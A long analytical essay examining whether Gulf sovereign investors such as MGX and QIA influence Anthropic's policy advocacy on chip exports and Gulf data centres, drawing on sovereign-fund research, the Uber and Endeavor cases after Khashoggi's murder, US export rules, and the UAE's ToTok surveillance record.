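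Amazon, Google and Microsoft already have much more of this power than MGX. Sales through cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. EconoTimes quotes the company's statement that the three "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Suppliers' contractual rights over Anthropic's financing add to this power, though Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't prove any supplier has used them to pressure the company. No known contract makes Anthropic depend on MGX. The American companies' position also shows that a lack of votes is a poor measure of influence.

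A large shareholder can usually get a meeting with the chief executive, too. The investor can use it to explain its government's view of chip exports, or to mention that a planned report would cause embarrassment. It doesn't need to threaten anyone, but the access is useful only if the executive listens. American securities law doesn't restrict what the investor says to the company, though it now limits what Anthropic's executives can say in return. A listed company that gives an investor important private information must generally publish it or get a promise of confidentiality.

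The stake may not give MGX much more access to executives. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is also the national security adviser of the UAE, which has a huge AI budget and close relations with Washington. He met American technology executives long before MGX owned part of Anthropic, and most of them would see him without a shareholding. QIA's staff, who don't hold such offices, may gain more access from being investors.

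Finally, Anthropic's employees may, without being asked, avoid subjects that could offend a shareholder. They only need to know who the shareholder is and believe that upsetting it would cause trouble for the company or their careers. A researcher might choose Chinese rather than Emirati surveillance as a case study, and a manager might cut a paragraph about the UAE because it seems likely to cause an argument. Neither decision would leave evidence of pressure, because nobody would have applied any.

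Newspapers have a similar problem with advertisers. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2021), by Graham Beattie, Ruben Durante, Brian Knight and Ananya Sen, compared how American newspapers covered car safety recalls. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. The effect should be weaker at Anthropic because it already has the Gulf funds' money, whereas car makers can stop advertising at any time. It could grow if Anthropic's staff expected the same governments to become customers.

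The IPO does little to reduce self-censorship. It makes any one investor less important, but it also gives the company more reasons to avoid all controversy. Journalists now examine Anthropic more closely, which may help because they can report obvious omissions. Anthropic could reduce the risk more directly by naming its Gulf shareholders whenever it publishes on authoritarian AI. Employees would then know they could discuss the subject.

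### What research on sovereign funds has found

Economists have studied whether state funds behave like ordinary shareholders, mostly by looking at share prices. In an event study, researchers measure how much a company's shares move when an investment becomes public, then subtract the movement they would have expected given the overall market. The difference estimates how other investors think the new shareholder will affect the company's value.

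*Firm Values and Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (2010), by Kathryn Dewenter, Xi Han and Paul Malatesta, applied this method to roughly 200 purchases and about 50 sales by sovereign funds. Share prices rose by about 1.5% on average when a fund bought and fell by a similar amount when one sold. Slightly more than half of the companies later experienced at least one event that might reflect the fund's monitoring or influence, such as a change in management or business with companies connected to the fund.

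This is evidence that state funds aren't always silent investors, but it doesn't show that the funds caused these events. Companies replace managers and sign contracts for many reasons, and a fund may buy into a company because it expects changes. The companies may also have welcomed some of the influence. A sovereign fund can help a company win business or permits in the fund's home country, which could raise the company's share price.

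*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) compared 1,018 sovereign fund investments in listed companies between 1980 and 2012 with almost 6,000 by private financial institutions. Share prices rose after both kinds of investment, but they rose less when the buyer was a sovereign fund. Over the next three years, sales growth and return on assets declined at the companies sovereign funds had bought into.

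The discount was larger when funds took board seats, and when funds under strict government control bought larger stakes. The researchers concluded that political influence reduces a company's value. Their findings support Anthropic's attempt to keep investors off the board, since state ownership seems to do more damage when it comes with formal power. MGX, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, resembles the funds that did worst, but its stake is small and there is no sign that it has a board seat.

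Jason Kotter and Ugur Lel, however, found in *Friends or Foes?* (2011) that sovereign funds resembled passive institutional investors, both in the companies they chose and in their later effect on performance. This disagrees with the findings of Dewenter and her colleagues partly because the two groups measured different things, and a fund can be involved in events at a company without changing its profits.

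None of these studies could detect the influence that would matter most at Anthropic. If the company softened a policy paper to please a Gulf government, a critic of the Emirates would consider it compromised. But its profits would be unaffected, and its share price might even rise because investors would see less political risk.

### Uber and Endeavor after the murder of Jamal Khashoggi

In October 2018, Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the kingdom's Istanbul consulate, a direct test for two American companies with Saudi investors. American intelligence later assessed that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), had approved the operation.

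PIF invested $3.5 billion in the ride-hailing company Uber in June 2016, for about 5% of its shares. PIF's managing director, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, joined Uber's board as part of the deal. PIF's stake was probably larger than the one MGX has in Anthropic, and CFIUS now treats a formal role like Al-Rumayyan's as more than passive.

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, withdrew from a Saudi investment conference after the murder, so the Saudi investment in Uber did not prevent every public gesture. But Al-Rumayyan kept his seat on Uber's board. In November 2019, six months after Uber listed its shares, an Axios interviewer asked Khosrowshahi about the Saudis. He called the killing a serious mistake and compared it to Uber's own mistakes with self-driving cars, one of which had killed a pedestrian. After a public outcry, he retracted the remark and said he did not believe it.

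The interview is suggestive because Khosrowshahi was evidently uncomfortable discussing a shareholder's crimes, even though PIF had no power to remove him and Uber, by then a listed company, no longer depended on private investors. He may simply have answered badly, but the subject was predictable and he chose to minimise it. Since a Saudi official sat on Uber's board, the case is better evidence about investors with a formal role than about passive ones. It also suggests that publicity can work against soft power, because the outcry led him to change his position within hours.

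Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, PIF, invested $400 million in the Hollywood talent and entertainment company Endeavor in 2018, for a stake reportedly between 5% and 10%. Endeavor returned the full sum in March 2019, five months after Jamal Khashoggi's murder. This showed that a company could end such an investment if it was willing to find the money elsewhere. Endeavor's chief executive, Ari Emanuel, didn't give up Saudi business permanently, though. TKO, the sports company he also runs, agreed in 2025 to create a boxing league with a Saudi partner.

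Anthropic could have followed Endeavor's example most easily while it was private, when the Gulf stakes were smaller and it had a say in transfers of its stock. A company can generally buy back shares only from a willing seller, unless its charter lets it redeem them. Buying out MGX would now cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars, far more than MGX paid for its stake. Anthropic also can't choose who buys its listed shares. It reportedly ruled out Saudi investors in 2024, but Saudi Arabia's PIF can now buy Class A stock on the Nasdaq without its consent.

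## Did Anthropic's advocacy or conduct change after the money arrived?

One way to look for soft power is to compare what Anthropic said and did before and after the Gulf funds invested. Four changes would be evidence of influence: dropping its objections to large chip sales to the Gulf, talking about authoritarianism as if it were only a Chinese problem, putting data centres in the region, and giving Gulf customers terms that nobody else gets.

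The comparison is rough, partly because it is unclear when the "before" period ends. QIA confirmed its investment on 2 September 2025, but Amodei had told staff in July that Anthropic would seek Gulf money, and he had presumably been considering it for some time. Because a company can keep quiet to attract an investor as well as to keep one, any change could have begun before the investment.

There is also little earlier advocacy to compare with Anthropic's later conduct. Its clearest public warning about Gulf data centres was the passage in its March 2025 submission to the White House, which named no country. There is no evidence that Anthropic publicly criticised the Abu Dhabi campus when President Trump announced it in May, months before any Gulf fund put money directly into the company.

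### The rule on Chinese-owned customers

Two days after QIA's announcement, Anthropic tightened its rules on who may use Claude. It already refused to sell in some countries, including China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). But Chinese companies had kept using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extends the ban to any company whose ownership puts it under the control of a barred country, wherever it operates. This covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country.

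Anthropic argued that the law in "authoritarian regions like China" can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that their employees would find it hard to refuse, regardless of their own preferences. It also feared that these companies would use distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of a better one.

The argument about state pressure fits G42 at least as well as it fits a typical Chinese company. G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, so the government would have little need for a law to get the company's cooperation. But Anthropic sells Claude in the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, so the ownership test doesn't apply to their companies. The four barred countries that Dawn lists are all American adversaries. In its announcement, Anthropic used "adversarial" and "authoritarian" almost interchangeably and named no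 country except China.

This is a narrow way to talk about authoritarianism, but Gulf money probably didn't cause it. Amodei had already called commercial sales in the Gulf a "pure positive" in the 2025 memo. The rule does suggest that Anthropic's worry about China is sincere, because acting on it was expensive. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars. (Cutting off Chinese developers also protects Anthropic from competitors, so the cost was not a pure sacrifice.)

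Under the rule, Anthropic treats a customer's owner as a danger when the owner has control, and its clearest example is a majority stake. By that standard, a fund with 2% or 3% of Anthropic is no threat, so the rule is consistent with the memo in this way too.

### What Amodei said about China and other autocracies

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip than the H20. Amodei attacked the decision the following month at the World Economic Forum in Davos, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The remarks that made the news were about China, not the Gulf.

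In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, far more than MGX reportedly paid in the February 2026 round. Two months later, Amodei publicly condemned Nvidia's business in China, so a large investment doesn't automatically silence him. But Anthropic's commercial interest matched his convictions on China, and he might be less bold about a subject that matters less to him.

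Later in January, Amodei repeated the comparison with North Korea in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long survey of the dangers of powerful AI. He dismissed the idea that America wins by spreading its technology to China, since China would develop its own chips regardless of US policy. China was several years behind in making the best chips in quantity, and he thought those would be the years that mattered.

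The essay also covers countries like the UAE, though its discussion of authoritarian states names no Gulf government. Amodei ranked the actors he most feared would use AI to seize power or entrench themselves:

1. the Chinese Communist Party;
2. democracies that are competitive in AI;
3. "non-democratic countries with large datacenters";
4. AI companies.

He described the third group as countries that have no frontier developers of their own but host large data centres, often built by companies from democracies. The UAE and Saudi Arabia fit this description well. He warned that such governments could seize the data centres and use the AI running there for their own ends. He was less worried about these countries than about China because they can't advance frontier AI themselves and most are less repressive.

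In a footnote, Amodei wrote that data centres in these countries could help democracies compete with China, especially if companies from democracies controlled them. He saw little risk in smaller sites, but "on balance" he advised caution about very large ones in countries where the rule of law is weaker.

This is the clearest softening in the record. In spring 2025 Anthropic had warned the government against such sites, and in the July memo Amodei wrote that the company opposed large training clusters in the Middle East. Six months later, in a footnote to his essay, he set out both sides and recommended caution. The timing is also awkward because Anthropic and MGX may well have been negotiating when he published the essay. Anthropic announced in February that MGX had co-led its latest round.

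Still, I doubt that he wrote the footnote to please an investor. An essay for general readers differs from a submission that asks for rules, and he did oppose very large sites. He also wanted some uses of AI for mass surveillance to count as crimes against humanity. And he raised the possibility, without quite adopting it, that once powerful AI exists, autocracy is "simply not a form of government that people can accept". Someone trying to please a hereditary ruler would be unlikely to publish that. MGX invested anyway, which suggests that it cares more about returns than about general criticism of autocracy.

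The passage's reasoning is weaker. Amodei was reassured by the difference between running frontier AI and developing it. But the danger he described elsewhere in the essay is a government controlling a huge number of copies of a finished model, which requires only the model's weights and enough chips. By his own account, a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi deserved more discussion than a footnote.

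Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called Amodei's essay "entirely consistent" with his earlier statements. He was judging the whole essay and did not discuss the footnote, so this is weak evidence that nothing had changed. But he reads Anthropic closely and often critically, and the retreat on data centres, if it was one, was small enough that he did not mention it.

### The 2026 paper on competition with China

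On 14 May 2026 Anthropic published *2028*, its fullest policy statement since the Gulf funds invested. The paper describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its export controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. In the other, the United States leaves the loopholes open and China nearly catches up.

Anthropic said it concentrated on the Chinese Communist Party because it considered the party the regime "most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism", and China the only country besides the United States with well-funded developers near the frontier. It added that it was concerned about any powerful authoritarian system with access to frontier AI, but the paper never mentions the Gulf, the UAE, Qatar or Saudi Arabia.

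The Gulf would have been relevant in at least two places. Current law lets Chinese companies use American chips in foreign data centres, and Anthropic wanted Washington to stop this. A giant campus in a Gulf country with close ties to China is an obvious concern. However, Anthropic took its example from a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia. Because Anthropic named the region with a reported case, its omission of the Gulf here needs no special explanation.

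The paper's other omission, Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres, is more surprising. In March 2025 Anthropic had warned that foreign powers could disrupt data centres in authoritarian countries. A year later, after the United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran in February 2026, Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, as Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) recounts. The attacks were an excellent example for Anthropic's earlier argument. Anthropic may have thought the subject out of place in a paper about China. It also had a reason for tact unrelated to its Gulf investors, because Amazon is one of its largest shareholders and suppliers.

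Anthropic's view of exports had also shifted. In April 2025 it had argued that chips and power equipment were so scarce that every large site built abroad would mean one fewer in the United States. In the 2026 paper, Anthropic asked the Trump administration to keep promoting American AI hardware and models abroad, because "locking in trusted American infrastructure now" would deny China a foothold. Both views can be right if the exports are modest, but Anthropic didn't say how large they should be or which countries should qualify.

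The new argument resembles the one Microsoft officials had made to the CSIS researchers for selling chips to the UAE. It also matches the Trump administration's policy, so Anthropic had as much reason to adopt it to please Washington as to please Abu Dhabi. Two weeks after the paper came out, Anthropic announced the funding round in which MGX and QIA increased their investments.

### American chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

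While Anthropic wrote about China, Washington was opening the Gulf to American chips:

| Date | Buyer | What Washington allowed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Microsoft, for its data centres in the UAE | Chips equal to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s, by Microsoft's account |
| 19 November 2025 | G42 (UAE) | The equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s |
| 19 November 2025 | HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | The equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s |
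| 10 July 2026 | The UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and certain American companies | AI chips in the UAE without a licence |

The official 2025 limits on chip exports are much lower than some published figures. Phenomenal World writes that G42 received permission to import 500,000 chips a year, but that figure comes from press reports about the preliminary agreement of May 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* limits G42 and Humain to 35,000 chips each and makes the approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) dates the statement to 19 November.

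At roughly two kilowatts each, including cooling, 35,000 GB300s would use about 70 megawatts, less than 2% of the planned five-gigawatt campus's capacity. That many chips is also below the 50,000 at one site for which Anthropic had wanted Washington to require a formal agreement, although each GB300 has the computing power of several H100s. Anthropic could therefore have said nothing about G42's licence without abandoning its earlier requests.

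The July 2026 rule goes much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security moved the UAE into the group of countries with the easiest access to controlled goods (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). UAE government agencies, two Emirati AI companies and a list of American ones no longer need a licence for AI chips. The Emirati companies are G42 and Core42, and the American ones include Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). It is unclear whether Anthropic is on the list.

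Some press reports exaggerated the change. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* points out that Washington must still approve each recipient by name and that the licensing rules remain. Approval of government agencies doesn't cover state-owned companies, and G42 and Core42 must reapply if they haven't become American companies by 6 April 2027. But a company on the list no longer needs permission for each purchase, so Washington has given up its most direct way to block a very large purchase.

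MGX is not on the list of exempt companies, but according to the Federal Register, the Bureau "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for chips and servers bound for the UAE. The government thus made it easier for one of Anthropic's shareholders to obtain goods that Anthropic had wanted strictly limited in the Gulf. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Warren condemned the decision and called for the commerce secretary to testify.

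Anthropic is not known to have objected publicly to any of these decisions. Its main policy paper from the year after the November licences contains no objection to them. Its silence on the July rule is weaker evidence, because there was no comment period. Anthropic wrote its long criticisms of 2025 in response to official requests for comment, whereas the Bureau issued this rule in final form with immediate effect. Anthropic may also have objected in private.

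Some of Anthropic's earlier conditions had been met, at least on paper. The Bureau of Industry and Security credited the UAE with a working system of export controls and has an officer in the country to watch for diversion. The Bureau added in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American data centres, a kind of foreign investment Anthropic had presented as a benefit of strict controls. But Anthropic had also wanted host countries to stop China from using the chips remotely, while the Bureau's explanation of the rule deals with the diversion of goods.

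### Anthropic's data centres and Gulf customers

Anthropic's known large sites are all in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment describes the huge cluster that Amazon built for the company in New Carlisle, Indiana. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centres in Texas and New York. There is no public evidence that it has trained a model in the Gulf or plans a data centre there.

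Anthropic's rivals have chosen to use data centres in the Gulf. Phenomenal World reports that OpenAI is a partner in Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster with G42, and runs its open models from data centres in Saudi Arabia, where xAI also plans to train models. So far, Anthropic appears to have kept to the distinction Amodei drew in the memo between taking the region's money and building there.

Anthropic may not have given up much by staying out of the Gulf. The Carnegie Endowment calculates that computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere, makes up most of the price of an AI data centre, so cheaper land and labour save relatively little. The Gulf's main attraction would be a faster start, because delays are expensive. Anthropic's promise to stay out was easy to keep if it could get enough power at home.

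Leased capacity is harder to check. Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a cloud company can run a finished model in a regional data centre to serve local customers. Amazon can now bring AI chips into the UAE without a licence. It is unclear whether any cloud company keeps Claude's weights in the Gulf. If one did, it would create the risk of theft that Anthropic described to the White House in March 2025, even without any training there.

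The best evidence about Anthropic's Gulf customers comes from The Intercept, which in June 2026 examined records from the domain name system (DNS), the public directory that links website names to numerical addresses. The records suggested that G42 and MGX had set up access to Claude and other Anthropic tools for their staff. Companies often add a code to their DNS entries to prove to a software supplier that they own a web address, which lets their employees sign in with work accounts.

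Such a record shows that someone at each company took a step towards using Claude, but not how many people use it, what they use it for, or how much the company pays. It isn't evidence of special treatment either, because any business in a country where Anthropic sells Claude can take the same step. G42 declined to comment, and MGX did not respond.

G42 is still a sensitive customer. The Intercept cites reporting and research that connect G42 to ToTok, a messaging app that the Emirati government allegedly used to spy on people. An engineer who had worked at G42 told WIRED that AI analysed all the app's calls and messages for anything the government considered suspicious. Anthropic's usage policy forbids this kind of surveillance, and in his memo Amodei made enforcement of that policy a condition of selling in the region. Outsiders cannot tell how well Anthropic enforces it.

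The most worrying special contract term would be an exemption from Anthropic's surveillance rules. Anthropic allows itself to adjust its restrictions for selected government customers, a practice it introduced for American agencies. No Gulf government is known to have a contract with such adjustments.

Gulf users lost access to Anthropic's best models for a time in 2026, but so did everyone else. In June the American government issued an export control directive against foreign nationals' use of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers without trying to sort them by nationality, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic then announced on its website that Fable 5 would return "globally" on 1 July, which presumably included the Gulf. The episode is therefore not evidence that Anthropic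 favoured or penalised Gulf customers. On 10 July, the American government dropped the licence requirement for G42's chips.

### Why Anthropic says so little about the Gulf

Since September 2025, Anthropic has campaigned against chip sales to China as hard as ever, while its warnings about data centres in the Gulf have been reduced to a footnote that names no country. The investors' influence could explain this, but so could a loss of hope that the US government would listen, or a sincere belief that China is the main danger.

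Investor influence would explain the mild footnote and the failure to mention Iran's attack on Amazon's data centres. Nobody at MGX would have had to ask for either, because staff can censor themselves. But there is no sign that Anthropic criticised the sale to Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN, which received the same licence as G42 on the same day. The Saudi sovereign wealth fund had no known stake in Anthropic in this period, so Anthropic could have criticised that sale if it were protecting only its shareholders. This weakens the case for influence but doesn't refute it, because Anthropic might have held back to avoid a criticism that would obviously apply to the UAE too, or because it wanted Saudi customers.

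The UAE also had little need of Anthropic's help, because its political connections could get it chips whatever Anthropic said in a policy paper. MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*. The UAE also supported the American campaign against Iran, and the Bureau cited that support as a reason for the July rule.

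That is also why Anthropic might have lost hope. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, Soliman (2026) calls the November approvals a core part of the administration's "Compute Diplomacy". Opposing them meant attacking one of the president's main foreign policies, and in early 2026 Anthropic was already in an open dispute with the Pentagon. One objection to this explanation is that Anthropic kept fighting chip sales to China after losing there too. But it had more reason to continue on China, because China hawks in both parties still wanted strict controls, while the UAE was an American partner in a war.

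Amodei's writing from before the money arrived supports the third explanation well. His essay on export controls and his newspaper article, both from January 2025, were already mostly about China. He later said he ranked China first because autocracies elsewhere generally lack frontier developers, which is a plausible reason. Even a hostile reader can accept that he means it. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's views on China to religious dogma, held with infallible faith and closed to contrary evidence. If that comparison is fair, it suggests that Anthropic sincerely holds those views, even though it also reflects badly on the company's judgement.

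A sincere belief that China is the main danger can't explain the change by itself, though. Anthropic already believed this in spring 2025, and it still warned about data centres in the Middle East. Something that changed afterwards must explain the difference, and the most important candidates are American policy and the Gulf money.

American policy changed before the money arrived. Washington embraced the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, when no Gulf fund had yet invested directly in Anthropic, and even then the company seems to have said nothing against it in public. It therefore seems most likely that Anthropic was mostly silent because it had lost hope of winning and really did prefer to fight over China. The investors' influence may have contributed, particularly in 2026, when Anthropic could easily have included a sentence about bombed data centres. A better test will come if Congress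 or a later administration reconsiders chip sales to the Gulf. Anthropic would then have a chance of winning, and if it still kept quiet, its shareholders' influence would be a much more convincing explanation.

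## Does it matter that authoritarian governments profit?

Anthropic makes its Gulf shareholders richer even if none of them ever influences the company. In the 2025 memo, Amodei accepted this as an unpleasant part of doing business. The problem is more serious if the profits pay for the things Anthropic wants to keep out of authoritarian hands. MGX is the best test case, because it reported a gain of about $20 billion and invests mainly in AI.

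The objection works like this:

1. Anthropic's growth makes MGX's shares more valuable.
2. MGX can sell the shares after its lock-up ends, or use its success to attract money from other investors.
3. MGX spends its money on AI, including data centres and stakes in other developers.
4. Some of these assets are in the UAE or under its government's control.
5. Data centres and the chips inside them are the AI supply chain, which Amodei said authoritarian governments should not get.
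6. Anthropic is therefore helping to finance what it opposes.

Keeping the investment "purely financial" limits what MGX can demand from Anthropic, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about what MGX can buy elsewhere with its profits.

### Where MGX puts its money

Most of MGX's known investments are outside the UAE. According to Tolomia (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX, backer of Anthropic and OpenAI*, MGX closed its first fund at $49 billion in July 2026, with money from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* names some of the 14 companies in the fund, and Varghese describes other MGX investments. Apart from Anthropic, the main ones are:

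| Investment | Business | Main location |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, xAI | AI models | United States |
| Databricks | Tools for building AI applications | United States |
| SpaceX | Rockets, and computing capacity for lease | United States |
| TikTok joint venture | Social media | United States |
| Aligned, Vantage | Data centres | Mostly the United States |
| Campus AI | Up to 3 gigawatts of planned data centres | France |
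| Isomorphic Labs | Drug discovery with AI | Britain |
| Binance | Cryptocurrency exchange | UAE |
| Khazna | Data centres | UAE |

According to Semafor, an MGX executive said the firm planned to invest $8 billion to $10 billion a year in AI, "primarily in the US". MGX doesn't publish the share that stays in the UAE, but the prices of its two known Emirati holdings allow a rough estimate.

Khazna is the G42 subsidiary that builds Microsoft's data centres in the UAE. MGX and the American investment firm Silver Lake became minority shareholders in March 2025, when the state telecoms company e& sold its stake (Khazna Data Centers, 2025). The sale was worth $2.2 billion, according to Middle East AI News' *Khazna welcomes MGX & Silverlake as e& makes $2.2 billion exit*. If the two firms bought e&'s shares between them, MGX paid less than that. MGX also put $2 billion into Binance, which is not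 part of the AI supply chain. Together, the two investments equal at most about 9% of the size of MGX's fund. The share could be higher if MGX has since given Khazna more money or bought assets it hasn't announced.

MGX's data centre business is large. Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026) reports that the companies MGX invests in expected to have contracts for more than eight gigawatts by the end of the year. That exceeds the five gigawatts planned for the Abu Dhabi campus, though contracted capacity has not necessarily been built. Khazna's whole network had a capacity of 360 megawatts when MGX bought a stake in it.

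Most of these investments are harmless or even welcome by Anthropic's own standards. The UAE's government can't send soldiers to seize a data centre in Texas, and Anthropic had told the Commerce Department that it wanted other countries to invest in American AI infrastructure. So the fourth step of the objection is weaker than it first appears.

But money that MGX earns abroad can still end up in the UAE. G42, which is building the Abu Dhabi campus, was one of MGX's two founding partners, so it presumably receives part of any profit that MGX pays out. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, attended MGX's board meeting in May 2026. Profits from America could also let Abu Dhabi's other funds spend more in the UAE, even if MGX spent nothing there.

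### Would the fund have made the money anyway?

A defender of Anthropic can reply that if the company had turned MGX away, MGX would have invested the money elsewhere and earned a return there. On this view, Anthropic is responsible only for the difference between that return and what MGX earns on its Anthropic stake.

Suppose a fund pays $5 billion for Anthropic shares that are later worth $25 billion. Its gain is $20 billion, but how much richer Anthropic has made it depends on the alternative:

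| What the fund would have done with the $5 billion | Gain from the alternative | Extra gain from choosing Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Earned 10% | $0.5 billion | $19.5 billion |
| Doubled it | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| Bought OpenAI at a $300 billion valuation and held it to $852 billion | $9.2 billion | $10.8 billion |

The last row is the most realistic, because MGX did invest in OpenAI at the $300 billion valuation, and Fortune puts OpenAI's latest private valuation at $852 billion. The calculation ignores dilution, which would make the gain from OpenAI smaller. Even compared with one of the best investments of the period, about half of the gain from Anthropic remains, so the reply only partly answers the objection.

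The reply is stronger if it considers what Anthropic could have foreseen. Investors as a group tend to price a share so that it is no better a deal than the alternatives. On that view, when MGX invested, it could expect to gain almost no more than it would have elsewhere, and the rest of its gain was luck. But Amodei is badly placed to use this argument, because anyone who shared his forecast of AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027, and expected Anthropic to be among the companies that built it, should have thought the shares were very cheap.

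### Is $20 billion enough to matter?

Sheikh Tahnoon heads a sovereign wealth empire reportedly worth $1.5 trillion, as CSIS noted. MGX's gain of about $20 billion is 1.3% of that. If the empire earned 5% a year, it would make that much in a little over three months. A ruler with that much money can build what he wants at home whether or not Anthropic succeeds.

The gain is much larger relative to Abu Dhabi's AI spending through MGX, equaling at least two years of the firm's planned investment. At the roughly $60,000 per chip that xAI reportedly budgeted in 2024, the gain would buy about 330,000 advanced chips, or 13% of the 2.5 million that could run on the planned campus.

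Which comparison is right depends on whether MGX can draw freely on the state's wealth. It probably can't, or doesn't want to, since it raised money from outsiders. Tolomia reports that MGX structured itself to do this so that it could make bigger deals than state capital alone would allow. A well-known success with Anthropic should make it easier for MGX to raise its next fund. But outside investors are entitled to part of the profits, so if MGX holds some of its Anthropic shares through the fund they invested in, the Emirati state gains less than the headline figure.

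### Are chips limited by licences or by cash?

The best reply to the reinvestment objection is that licences, not a lack of money, have limited how many chips Abu Dhabi can buy. While licences set the limit, an extra billion dollars would not buy it more chips. At $60,000 each, the 35,000 chips that G42's November 2025 licence allowed would cost $2.1 billion, which Abu Dhabi could easily afford without Anthropic. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, even argues that Gulf builders can raise capital far more cheaply than the big American cloud companies.

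This was a strong reply when Amodei wrote the memo, but it weakened in July 2026, when Washington let G42 import AI chips into the UAE without a licence. The remaining limits are power, construction and Nvidia's output. If chips are still as scarce as Anthropic described in April 2025, buyers compete for the same ones, and a richer buyer can outbid the others.

The reply also assumes that money can't buy licences, which Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee dispute. Their partisan report, *American National Security For Sale*, alleges that four days before the president's inauguration, an entity associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company for half a billion dollars. It then lists ten decisions that benefited the UAE, including G42's chip licence, and raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. The White House has denied any conflict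 of interest.

The order of events doesn't prove that the investment caused the decisions. Washington had other reasons to favour the UAE, such as its later support against Iran. If the allegation is true, though, the sum involved was only half a billion dollars, or 2.5% of MGX's gain from Anthropic. Sheikh Tahnoon had that money long before Anthropic went public, so Anthropic's success would have added little to the power he already had.

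The profits probably add only a little to the UAE's supply chain, though they could add more if chips remain exempt from licensing and Anthropic's shares keep rising. Neither point addresses a separate worry about what the same officials do to people at home.

### The surveillance record

A government can carry out surveillance without a five-gigawatt campus. The best-known Emirati case, the messaging app ToTok, dates from 2019, when AI was far weaker and Anthropic didn't exist yet.

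The UAE blocks calls on WhatsApp and FaceTime, and Emirati media promoted the chat app ToTok as a free alternative for foreigners who wanted to phone home. In December 2019 The New York Times reported that the government was using ToTok to track users' conversations, locations and images. The newspaper relied on American officials familiar with a classified assessment and on its own investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Popular United Arab Emirates chat app ToTok is a government spy tool* (2019). Google and Apple removed the app from their stores.

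Bill Marczak, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, traced the companies behind ToTok in a 2020 analysis. He explained on the cybersecurity podcast Malicious Life that the App Store listed the developer as Breej Holding, so he searched the company register of an Abu Dhabi economic zone and found a director named Hassan Al Rumaithi. A voter record gave the same birthday as news articles that described a martial arts fighter of that name as Sheikh Tahnoon's adopted son. Marczak also found that ToTok was originally called "Group 42 IM", after G42's full name. BuzzFeed News' *To Build Its COVID-19 Task Force, Las Vegas Partnered With A Company* reported that G42 was ToTok's only registered shareholder.

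Marczak also described a 2012 case in which someone targeted an Emirati activist with spyware from the Italian company Hacking Team. Researchers traced it to Sheikh Tahnoon's offices. Documents later leaked from Hacking Team showed that an entity Tahnoon headed had bought licences to spy on 1,000 people at once.

The people and organisations involved deny much of this. The UAE government rejected the report about ToTok and said its laws prohibit unlawful interception, according to Arab News' *UAE denies developing popular Mideast app as spy tool* (2019). ToTok's co-founder, Giacomo Ziani, said, "We are not linked to any government" in a video quoted in Fox Business' *ToTok co-founder pushes back after accusations app is UAE spy tool*. He also told the Associated Press, in an interview published in The Star's *Co-creator defends suspected UAE spying app called ToTok* (2020), that he knew of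 no ties between the project and Emirati intelligence. G42 has said it has no connection to DarkMatter, the Emirati surveillance firm, although BuzzFeed News found the two had shared staff, including Peng Xiao.

Ziani also cited a technical analysis by Patrick Wardle, a former National Security Agency employee, who had found no spyware or backdoors in the app. Wardle told Malicious Life that this was only half of what he had written. He had argued that a government doesn't need malware if millions of people willingly send their messages through an app it controls.

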